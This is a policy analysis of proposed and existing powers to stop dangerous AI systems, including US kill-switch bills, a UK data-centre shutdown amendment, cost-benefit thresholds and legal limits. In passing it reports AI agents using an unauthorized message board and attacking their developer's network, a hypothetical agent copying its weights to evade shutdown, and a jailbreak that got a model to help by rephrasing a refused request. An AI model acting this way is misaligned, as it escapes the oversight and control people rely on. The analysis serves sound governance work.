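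This seems to be a response to what had happened to Anthropic since June. Lutnick had shut down its models by letter, without going to a judge or giving reasons, and the Pentagon had tried to drive it out of defense work. Requiring a judge need not prevent action in an emergency, because a judge can act within hours when the evidence is ready. The harm threshold is more of a problem, because Commerce could not seek an order over an attack on a handful of hospitals that put 30 patients in danger.

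Amodei's 30 November outline again included government authority to block unsafe models, and added a possible waiting period of 60 to 90 days before companies could use a powerful new model to develop its successor. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, considered this far too weak. He and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control.

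| Proposal | Who could stop a model | Trigger | Status on 5 December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | A covered incident has occurred | In a House committee |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Secretary of Commerce | Present or impending catastrophic risk | In a House committee; Trahan is revising it |
| SAFE AI Act | Secretary of Commerce | Serious and immediate danger | Discussion draft |
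| MONITOR Act | New regulator in the Commerce Department | Developer lacks approval for release | Put forward in the Senate |
| Anthropic's draft | Federal judge, at Commerce's request | Near-term risk of mass casualties or over $1 billion in damage | Private draft |
| California's proposal | State officials | Developer refuses to contain a dangerous system | Recommendation |

### Arguments for and against a power to order a stop

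Supporters point out that no federal law requires developers to keep a working off switch. Lieu's office cites a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86% of voters wanted such a requirement. As Lieu's office describes the poll, voters were not asked whether the Department of Homeland Security should be able to use the switch.

Critics of the AI Kill Switch Act object to both parts. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* that a legal minimum would create "a sort of false baseline of safety". In his view, companies would meet the requirement and stop there, when they might otherwise have competed to be safer. The bill is open to this criticism because a company could comply with a switch that nobody had ever tested, which is a reason to require tests. Competition also did not lead OpenAI to stop its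 agents in June, when its staff saw them using an unauthorized message board.

Thierer also doubts that the government could use the power quickly enough against a real intrusion. The July attack supports his view, since it ended before anyone knew which company should receive an order. The June letter is a counterexample, since Anthropic disabled two models the same evening. Officials can act much faster when they already know which model they want to stop than when they have to trace an attack.

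Thierer thinks officials are more likely to use the power wrongly, and that a government kill switch over any information technology would be extremely dangerous if abused. Reason compares the bill with a 2010 proposal for an "internet kill switch", which its backers dropped partly because of fears for free speech. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because an order to one developer would leave the rest of the internet running. Thierer should worry more about the Secretary's power, after a covered incident, to suspend users the Secretary has identified as likely to break the law or merely the company's terms of service. The order would have to be proportionate to the incident, but an administration could try to use it to silence a critic.

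Supporters and critics make opposite predictions about how such orders would affect competition. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network says in the sponsors' announcement that "Brakes are the reason cars go fast", meaning that customers will trust developers who can control their agents. Thierer expects American companies to fall behind Chinese companies that American law does not govern. Maldonado worries in *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* that if Washington can cut off an American model without warning, buyers may spread their work over several suppliers or choose Chinese open-weight models.

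These predictions conflict less than they seem to. A bank may want its supplier to be able to stop a runaway agent and still fear that a government will suddenly shut down the whole model. Requiring developers to keep an off switch probably does little harm to competition, since large developers of hosted models can already switch them off. Giving the government power to order a shutdown could do more harm, depending on how predictable that power is.

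Maldonado would therefore give a developer a chance to fix a jailbreak before officials took further action, and would require officials to show that the dangerous ability is not already available from open-weight or foreign models. That test is sensible for a flaw like the one in Fable 5, because withdrawing one model achieves little if others can do the same. It makes no sense for an agent that is attacking somebody, such as one inside a hospital's computers, because other models may be equally capable but are not carrying out the attack.

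### What Congress is likely to do

H.R. 9917 was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November. Lieu wants the House to pass it before this Congress ends on 3 January. In an August interview, he argued that it was urgent because the most advanced hosted models were already hacking other companies (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). Any bill that has not become law by 3 January will have to be reintroduced in the next Congress.

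Its chances improve in January, when Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*) and Lieu will be the fourth-ranking House Democrat. The FRONTIER Act's prospects depend partly on whether Obernolte, its original Republican sponsor, accepts Trahan's changes. He had hoped for a committee hearing in November (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*), but had not joined her new version by 4 December.

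Much of their disagreement is about state law. The July text would stop states from imposing new obligations on developers in areas such as audits and incident reporting, whereas Trahan would let states keep stronger laws. Lieu also says he would reject a bill that prevented states from exceeding federal standards. Anthropic's draft would override some state laws. If Congress overrode state laws in broad terms, California might lose parts of its plan, perhaps including the shutdown power.

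President Trump is the larger obstacle. He prefers voluntary commitments and has resisted anything that might hold the industry back, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. If every member voted, Democrats would need up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. The SAFE AI Act so far has one Republican supporter.

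## Proposed orders to data centres and cloud providers

An official who cannot get a developer to stop a dangerous AI system could turn to the company that owns the computers running it. That company may operate a data centre, which is a building full of servers, or it may be a cloud provider, which rents out computing power and often leases space in other companies' data centres.

An order to the developer may not work, because the developer may be abroad, refuse to act or be unknown. The victim of an attack can usually see which internet address it comes from before anyone knows which model is behind it. That address may lead to a hosting company, though competent attackers route their attacks through other people's machines. If the attackers are using an open-weight model, its developer cannot stop their copy, but the cloud provider renting them a server can. The developer may also have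 lost control of its own systems. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents were attacking the company's internal network, and a developer in that position might not be able to carry out an order.

The drawback is that a host knows little about what its customers are doing, and its machines serve many of them at once.

### Alex Sobel's "last-resort powers"

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed a power of this kind in Britain in 2026, as an addition to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The bill updates the rules that protect essential services from cyberattacks. It also extends them to medium and large data centres, according to Hunton's *Draft UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill Enters UK Parliament* (2025). ControlAI, which campaigns for stricter AI laws, worked with Sobel on the proposal. Eleven other MPs, from three parties or sitting as independents, supported it.

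UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) would have allowed regulations giving the Secretary of State, a senior minister, "last-resort powers" to direct the shutdown of a data center or of an AI system that a data center uses or deploys. The amendment alone would not have created these powers, because ministers would still have had to make the regulations.

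The minister could have used the power only in an "AI security or operational emergency", which means having reasonable grounds to believe three things:

- There is a security or operational compromise of a network or information system that the bill protects.
- An AI system used or deployed by a data center caused the compromise or contributed to it, whether or not the system was acting autonomously.
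- The compromise has a reasonable likelihood of contributing to large-scale disruption of essential services, a significant weakening of national security, or severe, large-scale harm to human life.

This trigger has no minimum death toll or cost. If attackers had used a model to hack hospitals across Britain, the minister could have acted before any patient died. Under the American AI Kill Switch Act, officials might have to wait for ten deaths or $100 million in damage.

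Sobel told MPs on 2 June that the power would also apply where there was enough evidence that things would go wrong, and that it would cover the development of superintelligent AI (Parallel Parliament's *Preparedness for National Emergencies* (2026)). His text only partly supports this, because it requires an existing compromise. However, the bill defines "compromise" broadly enough to include anything that enables unauthorized access, so a newly created vulnerability in a hospital's network might count before anyone had exploited it.

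The amendment's definition of "used or deployed" is also a difficulty, because it requires a system to be made available to a substantial number of people in the UK or to essential services. A laboratory training a model for its own use has not made it available to anyone. Neither has a criminal gang that rents a server to run a private agent, although a court might apply the definition to the widely available model the agent was built on. The amendment could therefore have missed both threats Sobel described.

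### Equipment, drills and the High Court

The amendment had more detailed requirements for preparation. The regulations would have had to require operators of data centers used for AI to install the equipment needed to obey a shutdown order, provide the minister with secure communication channels, and hold regular emergency exercises. After a shutdown, an operator would have had to report on the incident and take steps to prevent another before reopening.

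Breaking these rules would have been a crime. If the minister reasonably believed that an operator was breaking them or was about to, officials could have closed the premises or turned off the systems. However, the text does not expressly make it a crime to ignore the shutdown order, so ministers would have needed to address that in the regulations.

The proposed text requires written notice and reasons "as soon as reasonably practicable" only when officials step in themselves. The operator could then ask the High Court to confirm, change or cancel the requirements, or to order compensation. An operator that received only a shutdown order would have had to rely on judicial review, the ordinary way of challenging a minister's decision. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* described broader protections, reporting that operators would get as much notice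 as possible and could challenge a decision in the High Court.

The minister would have had to report to Parliament within seven days of an order and try to arrange a debate in each House. The order would not have needed either House's approval and would have had no expiry date.

### From the Commons to the Lords

MPs debated the amendment with many others on 16 June, four days after the US government's order against Anthropic's models. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons technology committee, cited that order as evidence that a foreign government could disrupt Britain's digital services, according to Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). MPs voted 255 to 77 against a proposal for a strategy to reduce dependence on foreign technology, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems)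 Bill* (2026). Sobel's amendment did not become part of the bill either.

Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed a revised version in the House of Lords. UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026) shows that he extended the duties on data centres to cover "AI providers" as well, meaning anyone who deploys an AI system on a substantial scale. He also added prison sentences of up to two years for breaking the rules on preparation. His version would have let a minister give an order to either the data centre or the AI provider, and both would have had to practise for one.

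The August text also contained a drafting mistake. Clement-Jones had inserted a new subsection on penalties without updating the later cross-references, so the duty to give notice and the right to go to the High Court referred to the wrong provisions. Peers could have fixed this easily, but as written, an operator's main protection against a wrongful shutdown was not linked to the provisions it was meant to cover.

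The government rejected the idea in September, arguing that blocking dangerous models in Britain would achieve little if they were still available or being developed elsewhere, according to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), which relays a BBC report. That is a good argument against using a British power to prevent superintelligence, since the leading developers are mostly American. It is much weaker when an attack is coming from a server in Britain, because stopping that server interrupts the attack even if the same model is available in every other country.

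In ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, Mark Boost, who runs the British cloud company Civo, supported the power but said Britain's reliance on foreign technology companies was the other half of the problem. Boost has a commercial interest in that argument, though the June order against Anthropic's models gave it some support.

On 19 October the government proposed its own amendment to help it understand how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats (Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*). According to Miller, in *Cyber security*, it lets the government gather information when a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent causes an incident. When Onwurah asked for an example of what the clause would capture, the minister said he might have to write to her. This information could help officials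 decide whether to stop an agent, but the clause as Miller describes it does not let them stop one.

*British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn* (Martin, 2026) reported that peers defeated the government twice in October, over regular reviews of the legislation and a register of hostile foreign powers. Neither defeat concerned a shutdown power. The bill returned to the Commons on 24 November, and the two Houses must agree on the text before it can become law.

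### Powers the government has or is about to get

Sobel said that no "big red button" existed to shut down a dangerous data center. No law gives ministers a ready-made power to do so, but they can do more than his remark suggests.

Clause 43 of the same bill would let the government give directions to a regulated company, including the operator of a large data center, in response to a national security risk involving its systems. Hunton mentions directions to monitor systems more closely or to isolate high-risk networks. An order to disconnect one customer's machines would be similar. An order to close a whole building would be harder to justify, because a direction must be proportionate.

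In August, the technology minister Baroness Lloyd proposed extending clause 43 to other organizations that carry on essential activities or supply what those activities depend on. Ministers would normally need both Houses' approval before adding a new kind of organization. In an urgent case, they could add it through regulations that took effect at once but lapsed after 28 days, not counting long parliamentary breaks, unless both Houses approved them.

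Lloyd also proposed letting a minister issue directions about suppliers, such as ordering a hospital to stop using or disable a foreign company's AI product. This would protect the hospital, but the product would keep running for everyone else. The minister could forbid the hospital to reveal that the order existed, which might leave it unable to explain to patients why a service had failed.

The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 is already in force and much broader. Under Part 2, the government can make emergency regulations if an emergency is happening or about to happen. An emergency is an event that threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment, or war or terrorism that threatens serious damage to the country's security. Damage to welfare can include loss of life or disruption of health services, water, energy or communications. The government can make these regulations only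 if the need for them is urgent and existing laws would be too slow or might not be effective enough.

The regulations can do almost anything an Act of Parliament could do, including taking or destroying property, as long as they are proportionate, so they could probably close a data centre. The monarch normally makes them on ministers' advice, but a senior minister can make them alone if involving the monarch would cause serious delay.

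| | Sobel's amendment | Clause 43 of the bill | Civil Contingencies Act, Part 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trigger | AI-related compromise with a catastrophic risk | Risk to national security involving a company's systems | Urgent emergency that other laws may not handle |
| Duration | No limit | Until revoked, subject to review | 30 days, after which ministers can make new regulations |
| Parliament's role | Report within seven days; no vote required | No vote on an individual direction | Regulations lapse seven days after ministers present them unless both Houses approve |
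| Could it stop a data center? | Yes, expressly, once regulations existed | Probably, if a full stop was proportionate | Probably |
| Position on 5 December 2026 | Not in the bill | In the bill | In force |

The Civil Contingencies Act gives the widest power, but under the strictest parliamentary control. Governments have been reluctant to use it. During the coronavirus pandemic, ministers relied on public-health law and a new Act instead. Regulations made under the Act cannot create a crime punishable by more than three months in prison, which might not deter a large company.

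If clause 43 becomes law, ministers would also have to explain why they could not use it instead of emergency regulations. They could give a reasonable explanation if the danger was to life but not clearly to national security, or if clause 43 did not cover the company that had to act.

Sobel's amendment would therefore have added less legal authority than its supporters suggested. Its main contribution would have been the equipment and the drills. Without them, a minister could make emergency regulations, but staff at the data center might not know how to check that the order was genuine or which switch to use.

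### American proposals and Perez's infrastructure power

American proposals for cloud providers have mostly focused on identifying customers. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule on verifying foreign customers, but it was not final when President Trump returned to office a year later. The proposal goes back to an order Trump signed in January 2021, which also let Commerce restrict or ban accounts held by particular foreigners, or by customers in particular countries, if they were being used for malicious hacking. Neither measure would have helped against American attackers.

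California's vetoed SB 1047 would have applied to customers of any nationality. A company operating a large computing cluster would have had to record who a customer was and what the computing was for, and be able to promptly shut down any resources the customer was using to train or run models. These duties would have applied only when a customer used enough computing power to train one of the very large models the bill covered, so they would not have covered a customer running an agent on a few chips.

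The AI Kill Switch Act might apply to a cloud company that sells access to a powerful model and earns enough from it, but not to one that only rents out computing hardware. The proposed Remote Access Security Act would let officials require licenses for foreigners to use controlled chips over the internet. This could deny them computing power in advance, but the act is not designed to stop an AI agent that is already running.

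Perez proposes a more general public emergency power over the companies that control the servers, chips and electricity an AI system depends on. An official could use it without the developer's cooperation. Orders under this power would carry the same safeguards he wants for other emergency orders, including a short expiry and conditions for restarting. Sobel's amendment includes conditions for restarting but no expiry.

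A power to close data centres could have helped against the Conficker worm, which only volunteers worked to contain. But data centres also host newspapers, banks and political parties, so a minister who could close one on suspicion could silence a critic, even by accident. This is a reason to make officials use the narrowest order that would work, though that requires more preparation than it might seem.

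### A dangerous agent beside a hospital's records

Suppose a cloud provider leases two floors of a data centre in west London. A hospital keeps its patient records on the provider's servers. Another customer, who paid with a stolen credit card, is using the provider to run an AI agent that is breaking into water companies' control systems. The agent uses an open-weight model, so no developer can stop it.

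Officials who know which building the agent is in, but not which server, can order the operator to cut all power, including from batteries and backup generators. But this takes every customer in the building offline, including doctors who need records of patients' allergies and prescriptions. It also erases the servers' working memory, which may hold the agent's latest instructions and the passwords it has stolen.

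A targeted order has to go to the cloud provider, because the data centre's operator can see the hardware but not the programs customers run on it. The order must identify the right account or machine. An internet address may be enough, but only if the order also gives the exact time of the attack, since providers reassign addresses between customers. The order should tell the provider to disconnect the machine from the network without erasing it, copy its memory and logs, and stop the customer from starting new machines. The water companies then have to confirm that the attack has stopped.

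Officials may not be able to identify the exact server running the agent. Suppose they can narrow the search to 40 of a data centre's 4,000 servers, and two of those 40 hold hospital records. The provider could disconnect the other 38 immediately and move the records before disconnecting the last two. This would interrupt about 1% of the data centre's servers, though the agent might run for a few more minutes if it was on one of the last two.

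A full power-down could still be the better choice. Officials should probably cut the power if finding the agent would take six hours, the water supply is in immediate danger and the hospital can switch to a backup elsewhere in ten minutes. They should keep looking for the agent if the hospital has no backup and the agent has reached only the water companies' billing systems. To decide quickly, they would need to know which essential services use the building and whether those services have backups. Sobel's drills might have revealed this, but his text did not require operators to keep a list of these services and their backups.

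His definition might not have covered this agent either, because the customer had not made it available to the public or to essential services. A clause 43 direction to the cloud provider would suit the case better if the minister considered the attack a threat to national security.

Stopping the agent completely in London may not end the attack, because the agent could have rented a second server in Singapore the day before and copied its program, the model's weights and the stolen passwords there. If the same cloud provider owns that server, a British order might reach it. Lloyd's proposed directions about suppliers, for example, could require a company to act outside the UK, and a provider with a large British business would have good reason to obey unless local law forbade it. Onwurah cited an estimate that Amazon and Microsoft hold 70% to 80% of Britain's public cloud market, so those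 two companies could search many of the places where a copy is likely to be.

If the second server belongs to a company with no business in Britain, ministers would need help from Singapore's government or from the company itself. Until that help came, the water companies would have to change their passwords and block the new address. The disconnected machine in London might hold the best evidence of where the other copies are, if nobody has cut its power.

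## Limits on emergency orders: evidence, review, expiry and restart

An official with the power to stop an AI system can act too late or without good cause. Delay hurts the people the system harms, who usually had no say in how it was built or run. A needless stop loses the developer sales and also hurts its customers. Fable 5's users included hospitals and researchers as well as businesses when Anthropic withdrew it in June 2026, according to British lawmakers whom Maldonado cites.

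Rules that make one mistake rarer usually make the other more common. Perez gives an example from public transport. Washington's transit authority once avoided publicizing the stop buttons on its escalators because it feared pranks, and ordered prominent signs only after an escalator strangled a rider. But easy access also invites misuse. One British train operator recorded 219 malicious uses of its passenger alarms in 2018, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay, or about 19 minutes each. Most people would accept such delays to save a life. Switching off a widely used AI model is far more disruptive, so the trade-off is harder to judge.

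### When a stop is worth its cost

A simple rule is to order a stop when *p* × *H* × *s* > *C*, where *p* is the probability of the harm, *H* is its size, *s* is the share the order would prevent, and *C* is the cost of stopping.

Suppose an attack would cause $10 billion of damage, and an emergency order would prevent half of it but cost $500 million in lost sales and disruption. If the attack is coming, the order prevents $5 billion of damage. Dividing $500 million by $5 billion gives a threshold of 10%, so officials should issue the order if they think the attack is more likely than that.

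If the chance of harm were exactly 10%, nine out of ten orders would turn out to have been unnecessary. Ten orders would cost $5 billion in total and prevent one loss of $5 billion. Even good judgment would produce many false alarms, so a court or legislature that reviews a needless order should ask what officials knew when they gave it.

The threshold changes a great deal with the facts:

| Case, with $10 billion of possible harm | Share prevented | Cost of the order | Threshold |
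| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full stop, as above | 50% | $500 million | 10% |
| Full stop, but hospitals also depend on the model | 50% | $2 billion | 40% |
| Full stop, but most attackers have their own copies | 5% | $500 million | 100% |
| Closing the attackers' accounts | 40% | $10 million | 0.25% |

The formula doesn't include a method for estimating the probability of harm. In the dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic might have put the chance of serious harm at 1% and the government at 30%, and they would have reached opposite conclusions using the same formula. The formula also treats every loss as a sum of money that a later gain could offset. That may be true of lost customers, whom a developer can win back, but leaked weights and deaths are permanent. This is a reason to act at a lower probability when the harm can't be undone. Patient deaths caused by a stop would also be permanent, so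 they too should weigh more than a recoverable loss.

The largest omission from the $500 million figure is abuse of power. An official who wants to punish a company can overstate the danger. The figure also leaves out the effect on other companies that learn to keep quiet.

### Evidence and the trigger

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, would let governors declare an AI emergency only on objective, verifiable findings. Neither public anxiety nor a laboratory's internal warning that nobody independent had examined would be enough. It suggests relying on a technical body independent of the company whose system was involved, or on specific kinds of incidents, such as an AI system disrupting the power grid. If fear alone were enough, a governor could declare an emergency at any time, since 17% of Americans in a poll Cato cites thought it almost certain that advanced AI would destroy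 humanity.

Cato also says its reforms would not prevent a governor from responding in the first hours of a crisis. That is hard to reconcile with requiring independent findings before the governor acts. The attack on Hugging Face lasted three days, and the outside investigators later spent six days at OpenAI working out what had happened. Waiting for a power failure would avoid that problem, but officials would then be too late to prevent the first failure. A workable compromise would let officials act for a day or two on credible evidence from any source and require independent findings for anything longer.

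Evidence from outside the developer can also come from an interested party. Amazon, whose research prompted the June order, both invests in Anthropic and competes with it, as the transatlantic policy think tank CEPA points out. Anthropic privately showed Amazon's paper to the security expert Katie Moussouris. The researchers had planted flaws in program code. Fable 5 refused to review it for security problems but complied when they asked it to "fix this code". Moussouris concluded that the export controls harmed American cybersecurity, because defenders make the same request every day. Her criticism is plausible, but Anthropic had chosen her. A standing panel appointed before any dispute would be harder for either side to dismiss.

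### The narrowest measure that works

Officials should compare a full stop with the next best measure as well as with doing nothing. In the table, closing the attackers' accounts would prevent $4 billion of harm if the attack happened, and a full stop would prevent $5 billion. The full stop would prevent $1 billion more harm but cost $490 million more, so it is worthwhile only if the attack is more than 49% likely. If the probability is between 0.25% and 49%, officials should close the accounts and leave the model running.

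Courts may insist on a similar comparison. After the blowout on the Deepwater Horizon oil rig in 2010, the Interior Department banned deepwater drilling for six months. A federal judge blocked this "blanket moratorium, with no parameters" because the department had assumed that every deepwater rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. The department withdrew the ban and issued another with the same effect, which an appeals court later held was not contempt of court. Perez reports that rigs left the Gulf of Mexico and that two drilling companies later went bankrupt. An agency that stopped every company's AI agents because one company's agents had escaped would need evidence that the other companies' agents had the same fault.

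Maldonado suggests two steps between asking for a repair and ordering a blackout. Officials could have the developer add safeguards against the dangerous behavior, or limit the most capable models to vetted customers. Both suit a jailbreak that nobody has yet used to cause harm, because officials have time to see whether the milder measure works.

### Governors' emergency powers and the lessons of the pandemic

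A governor might try to stop an AI system without any new law. Legislators wrote many state emergency statutes with floods, fires and enemy attacks in mind, according to Cato, but the statutes often define a disaster to include any "man-made" event that threatens life or property. Once a governor declares a disaster, many of these statutes let the governor suspend regulatory laws, restrict movement and commandeer private property. Weiss (2021) found in *Binding the Bound* that these statutes give governors virtually all the power to make emergency rules.

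Suppose AI agents are shutting down a state's hospitals. The governor could declare a man-made disaster, commandeer the data center running the agents and have its staff disconnect them. This would stretch the law, because legislators presumably had trucks and warehouses in mind, but its wording might allow it. The order would work only if the data center was in the state. Suspending regulatory laws would not help, since no regulation keeps the agents running, and might remove privacy or safety rules that protect the victims.

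Pandemic-era disputes suggest that courts and legislators may not accept such broad readings. In 2020 the Michigan Supreme Court struck down a 1945 law that the governor had been using to extend emergency measures. It held, by four votes to three, that the law gave the governor sweeping power for an indefinite time without enough guidance from the legislature. Schwab (2026), in *Gubernatorial Emergency Powers*, notes that the judges divided on party lines and that other states' highest courts rejected similar arguments.

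In May 2021, Pennsylvania's voters limited emergency declarations to 21 days unless the legislature extends them. The measure passed by about 52% to 48% in the kind of primary that usually draws few voters. Kentucky set a 30-day limit and required the attorney general's approval before a governor could suspend a statute. Ohio set a 90-day limit. Schwab counts sixteen states, home to about 43% of Americans, where governors lost emergency powers. Texas allowed only its legislature to restrict business operations, a rule that could prevent its governor from closing a data center.

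Cato's lesson is that legislators should set limits before anyone uses the powers, because limits that come afterwards are reactive and needlessly partisan. In addition to an objective trigger, it wants:

- a declaration to lapse unless the legislature ratifies it within a short period, such as 14 days;
- a fixed duration, with a new vote and new evidence for every renewal;
- a list of the powers available in an AI emergency, leaving out the most sweeping, such as commandeering property or suspending unrelated laws.

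The last proposal would remove the one power that might have stopped the agents attacking the hospitals. A legislature that adopted it would need to replace that power with a narrower one, such as the power to order a host to disconnect particular machines.

Schwab, a former general counsel of Pennsylvania, thinks deadlines of 10 to 30 days severely hamper disaster response. In his hypothetical example, tornadoes in Kentucky breach a dam, and recovery work and federal aid will stall unless a part-time legislature reconvenes within 30 days. He would allow 60 to 90 days, call the legislature into session automatically if the emergency continues, require regular reports, and let legislators cancel a single order without ending the emergency declaration. After about six months, the voters could decide.

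His objection is much stronger for rebuilding a town than for switching off a model. The June controls on Anthropic lasted 18 days, and a developer losing customers cannot wait three months for a vote. Letting legislators cancel a single order is useful in both cases, because they could allow a model to restart while hospitals continued to receive emergency aid.

A ratification deadline works only if the legislature can meet, and an attack on communications or transport might prevent that. *In Event of an (AI) Emergency* (Frazier, 2024) examines the provisions in state constitutions for keeping government running after such an attack. A state could let a small group of legislative leaders extend an order for a few days if the full legislature cannot assemble.

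### Expiry and quick review

An expiry date does little to limit an emergency order if the official who issued it can renew it alone. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, a presidential emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it. The Cato Institute, in advice to Congress, reports that 40 such emergencies were in force by 2022, including one declared in 1979 over the Iran hostage crisis. Congress had meant to keep the power to end emergencies itself, but a 1983 Supreme Court decision largely removed that power.

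For AI, a judge or an independent panel could approve renewals, based on new evidence each time. A short first order also makes the decision easier. Suppose the $500 million stop from the earlier example lasts ten days and costs $50 million a day. If any attack would come on the first day, stopping the model for that day alone gives the same protection at a tenth of the cost, and the threshold falls from 10% to 1%. Officials could then justify one day on weak evidence, but would need much better evidence for the other nine.

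Perez points out that the AI Kill Switch Act provides a quick first appeal but sets no time limit on an order and no conditions for restarting. A company could remain shut down indefinitely without knowing what it had to fix.

Reporting to the legislature is a weaker check than a vote, but it need not delay an order. Officials could send their reasons within a few days, with sensitive details in a confidential annex. Maldonado writes that the government settled its dispute with Anthropic in June through private letters, so nobody else learned what standard the company had failed or later met.

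### Conditions for restart

Air safety regulators let grounded aircraft return to service once they are repaired. In January 2013, the FAA grounded the Boeing 787 after two battery incidents, and airlines could resume flights once they had modified the battery system by an approved method. Neither that order nor the 737 MAX grounding set a return date or made airlines wait for the accident investigation to finish.

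Keeping a model off until its developer proves it safe conflicts with automatic expiry. Expiry may let a dangerous model restart without a repair, while an agency can keep a model off by never accepting the developer's proof. Using the two rules in sequence avoids most of this problem. The first order would expire automatically within days. A longer one would require a hearing and would list the repairs the developer must make, who will test them and how soon the tester must report. Fable 5 returned in roughly this way, in stages after a repair, but only because the two sides negotiated it.

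A safe restart also depends on the condition the stop left the system in. Perez describes how, before the 2013 train disaster in Lac-Mégantic, firefighters shut down a burning locomotive on a parked oil train. That left no engine running to supply the air brakes, and the hand brakes could not hold the train by themselves. Stopping an AI agent that runs a water system could similarly leave pumps and valves in dangerous positions. Before the agent restarts, someone should check the pumps and valves, cancel any tasks it had scheduled and change the passwords it held.

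### Compensation for a needless stop

If officials act on a 10% probability of harm, most of the companies they stop would not have caused harm. Compensating those companies would spread their losses across the public that the orders protect. It would also give developers less reason to hide flaws. Maldonado warns that companies will share less about vulnerabilities if openness leads to a recall.

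An agency that had to pay full compensation from its own budget might hesitate during a real attack, so the money should come from general funds. A developer whose carelessness caused the alarm should not profit from it. A sensible rule would pay for proven losses when the alarm turned out to be unfounded, provided that the developer had taken reasonable precautions and given officials accurate information. Customers such as hospitals might have a better claim than the developer because they had no control over the model.

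### Constitutional objections in the United States

A company would probably argue first that an immediate order denies it due process, which normally requires notice and a hearing before the government takes away property. The Supreme Court has long allowed officials to act first in an emergency if a prompt hearing follows. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), it upheld a law that let officials halt a dangerous mine immediately. The operator could ask for temporary relief, and officials had to answer within five days. An AI law with equally quick review should survive a due process challenge. An order that gives no reasons is harder to defend, because the company cannot answer evidence it has not seen.

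The strength of the free-speech objection depends on what the government demands. Özden (2026), in *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn’t Make*, relies on *303 Creative v. Elenis*, in which the Supreme Court held in 2023 that Colorado could not force a web designer to make wedding websites for same-sex couples. Özden argues that Anthropic's method of training Claude likewise expresses values, so the government cannot compel the company to make a version with different values. That is a good argument against forced retraining, but a stop order does not require the company to express anything.

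A stop order prevents people from using the model to write and read, and *Governing AI R&D* predicts that courts will protect what people create with it. The paper predicts that courts will probably also protect training algorithms, because engineers read and discuss them, but not weights, which only instruct a machine. The government's best argument is that the order is meant to prevent hacking, regardless of the ideas users express. A court that agreed would require only that the order be substantially related to an important public interest.

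A court might treat a complete ban as censorship in advance. The government would then have to show "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage, the test from the 1971 case about newspapers publishing the Pentagon Papers. An ongoing attack on hospitals might meet that test, but a jailbreak that had harmed nobody probably would not. An order that blocks only help with hacking would be easier to defend than one that also blocks help with drafting letters.

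The Fifth Amendment also requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use. Musser (2026), in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*, explains that trade secret law is often the only legal protection AI companies have for their model weights, and that the Supreme Court recognized trade secrets as property in 1984. A rule that destroys all of a property's value may automatically count as a taking. Otherwise, courts consider how much value the owner lost, what investors could reasonably expect and the character of the government's action.

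A temporary stop leaves the weights secret and usable later, so it is unlikely to destroy all their value. Musser adds that the government can sometimes take property in an emergency without paying, and Schwab found that courts generally rejected compensation claims over pandemic business closures. Ordering permanent deletion would be riskier for the government. Musser, who writes mainly about laws that force disclosure, recommends letting companies seek compensation through arbitration, which makes a court less likely to strike down the whole law.

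States can also be accused of interfering with federal policy or with commerce in other states. In December 2025, President Trump directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, and the department announced a task force for this in January. According to a Harvard Law Review essay, the directive is at odds with how the law has developed. An executive order cannot override a state law by itself; that takes an act of Congress or a rule that Congress has authorized. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although most of the affected farms were in other states. By the same reasoning, California could probably bar a dangerous model from its own market, but an order to shut the model down worldwide would be much harder to defend.

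### Political retaliation and the danger of delay

The June order shows how hard it is to tell caution from revenge. Rozenshtein noted that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities, and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth used the occasion to celebrate having "kicked [Anthropic] out of our building". CEPA sees a pattern of the administration increasing pressure each time the company refuses a request. Tech Policy Press' *Trump's Anthropic Ban Is Lawless. Congress Must Respond With a Law* argues that the earlier federal ban on Anthropic violated its rights to free speech and due process. A judge in California later found constitutional violations in that dispute. But Commerce lifted the June controls after a repair, which a purely vindictive official would have had little reason to do.

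Officials could reduce the suspicion by applying the same written test to every model with similar abilities and publishing the results. In a June essay, Dario Amodei supported a power to block models but asked for protection "against political favoritism or arbitrary decisions." The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* recommends that the administration start with executive measures, but also calls for a law because the next administration could undo those measures. Someone would still have to enforce the law. A proposal in the Yale Journal on Regulation for how courts should judge emergency measures is meant only for democracies where courts actively review such measures, other institutions can check the government, and the measures have clear end dates.

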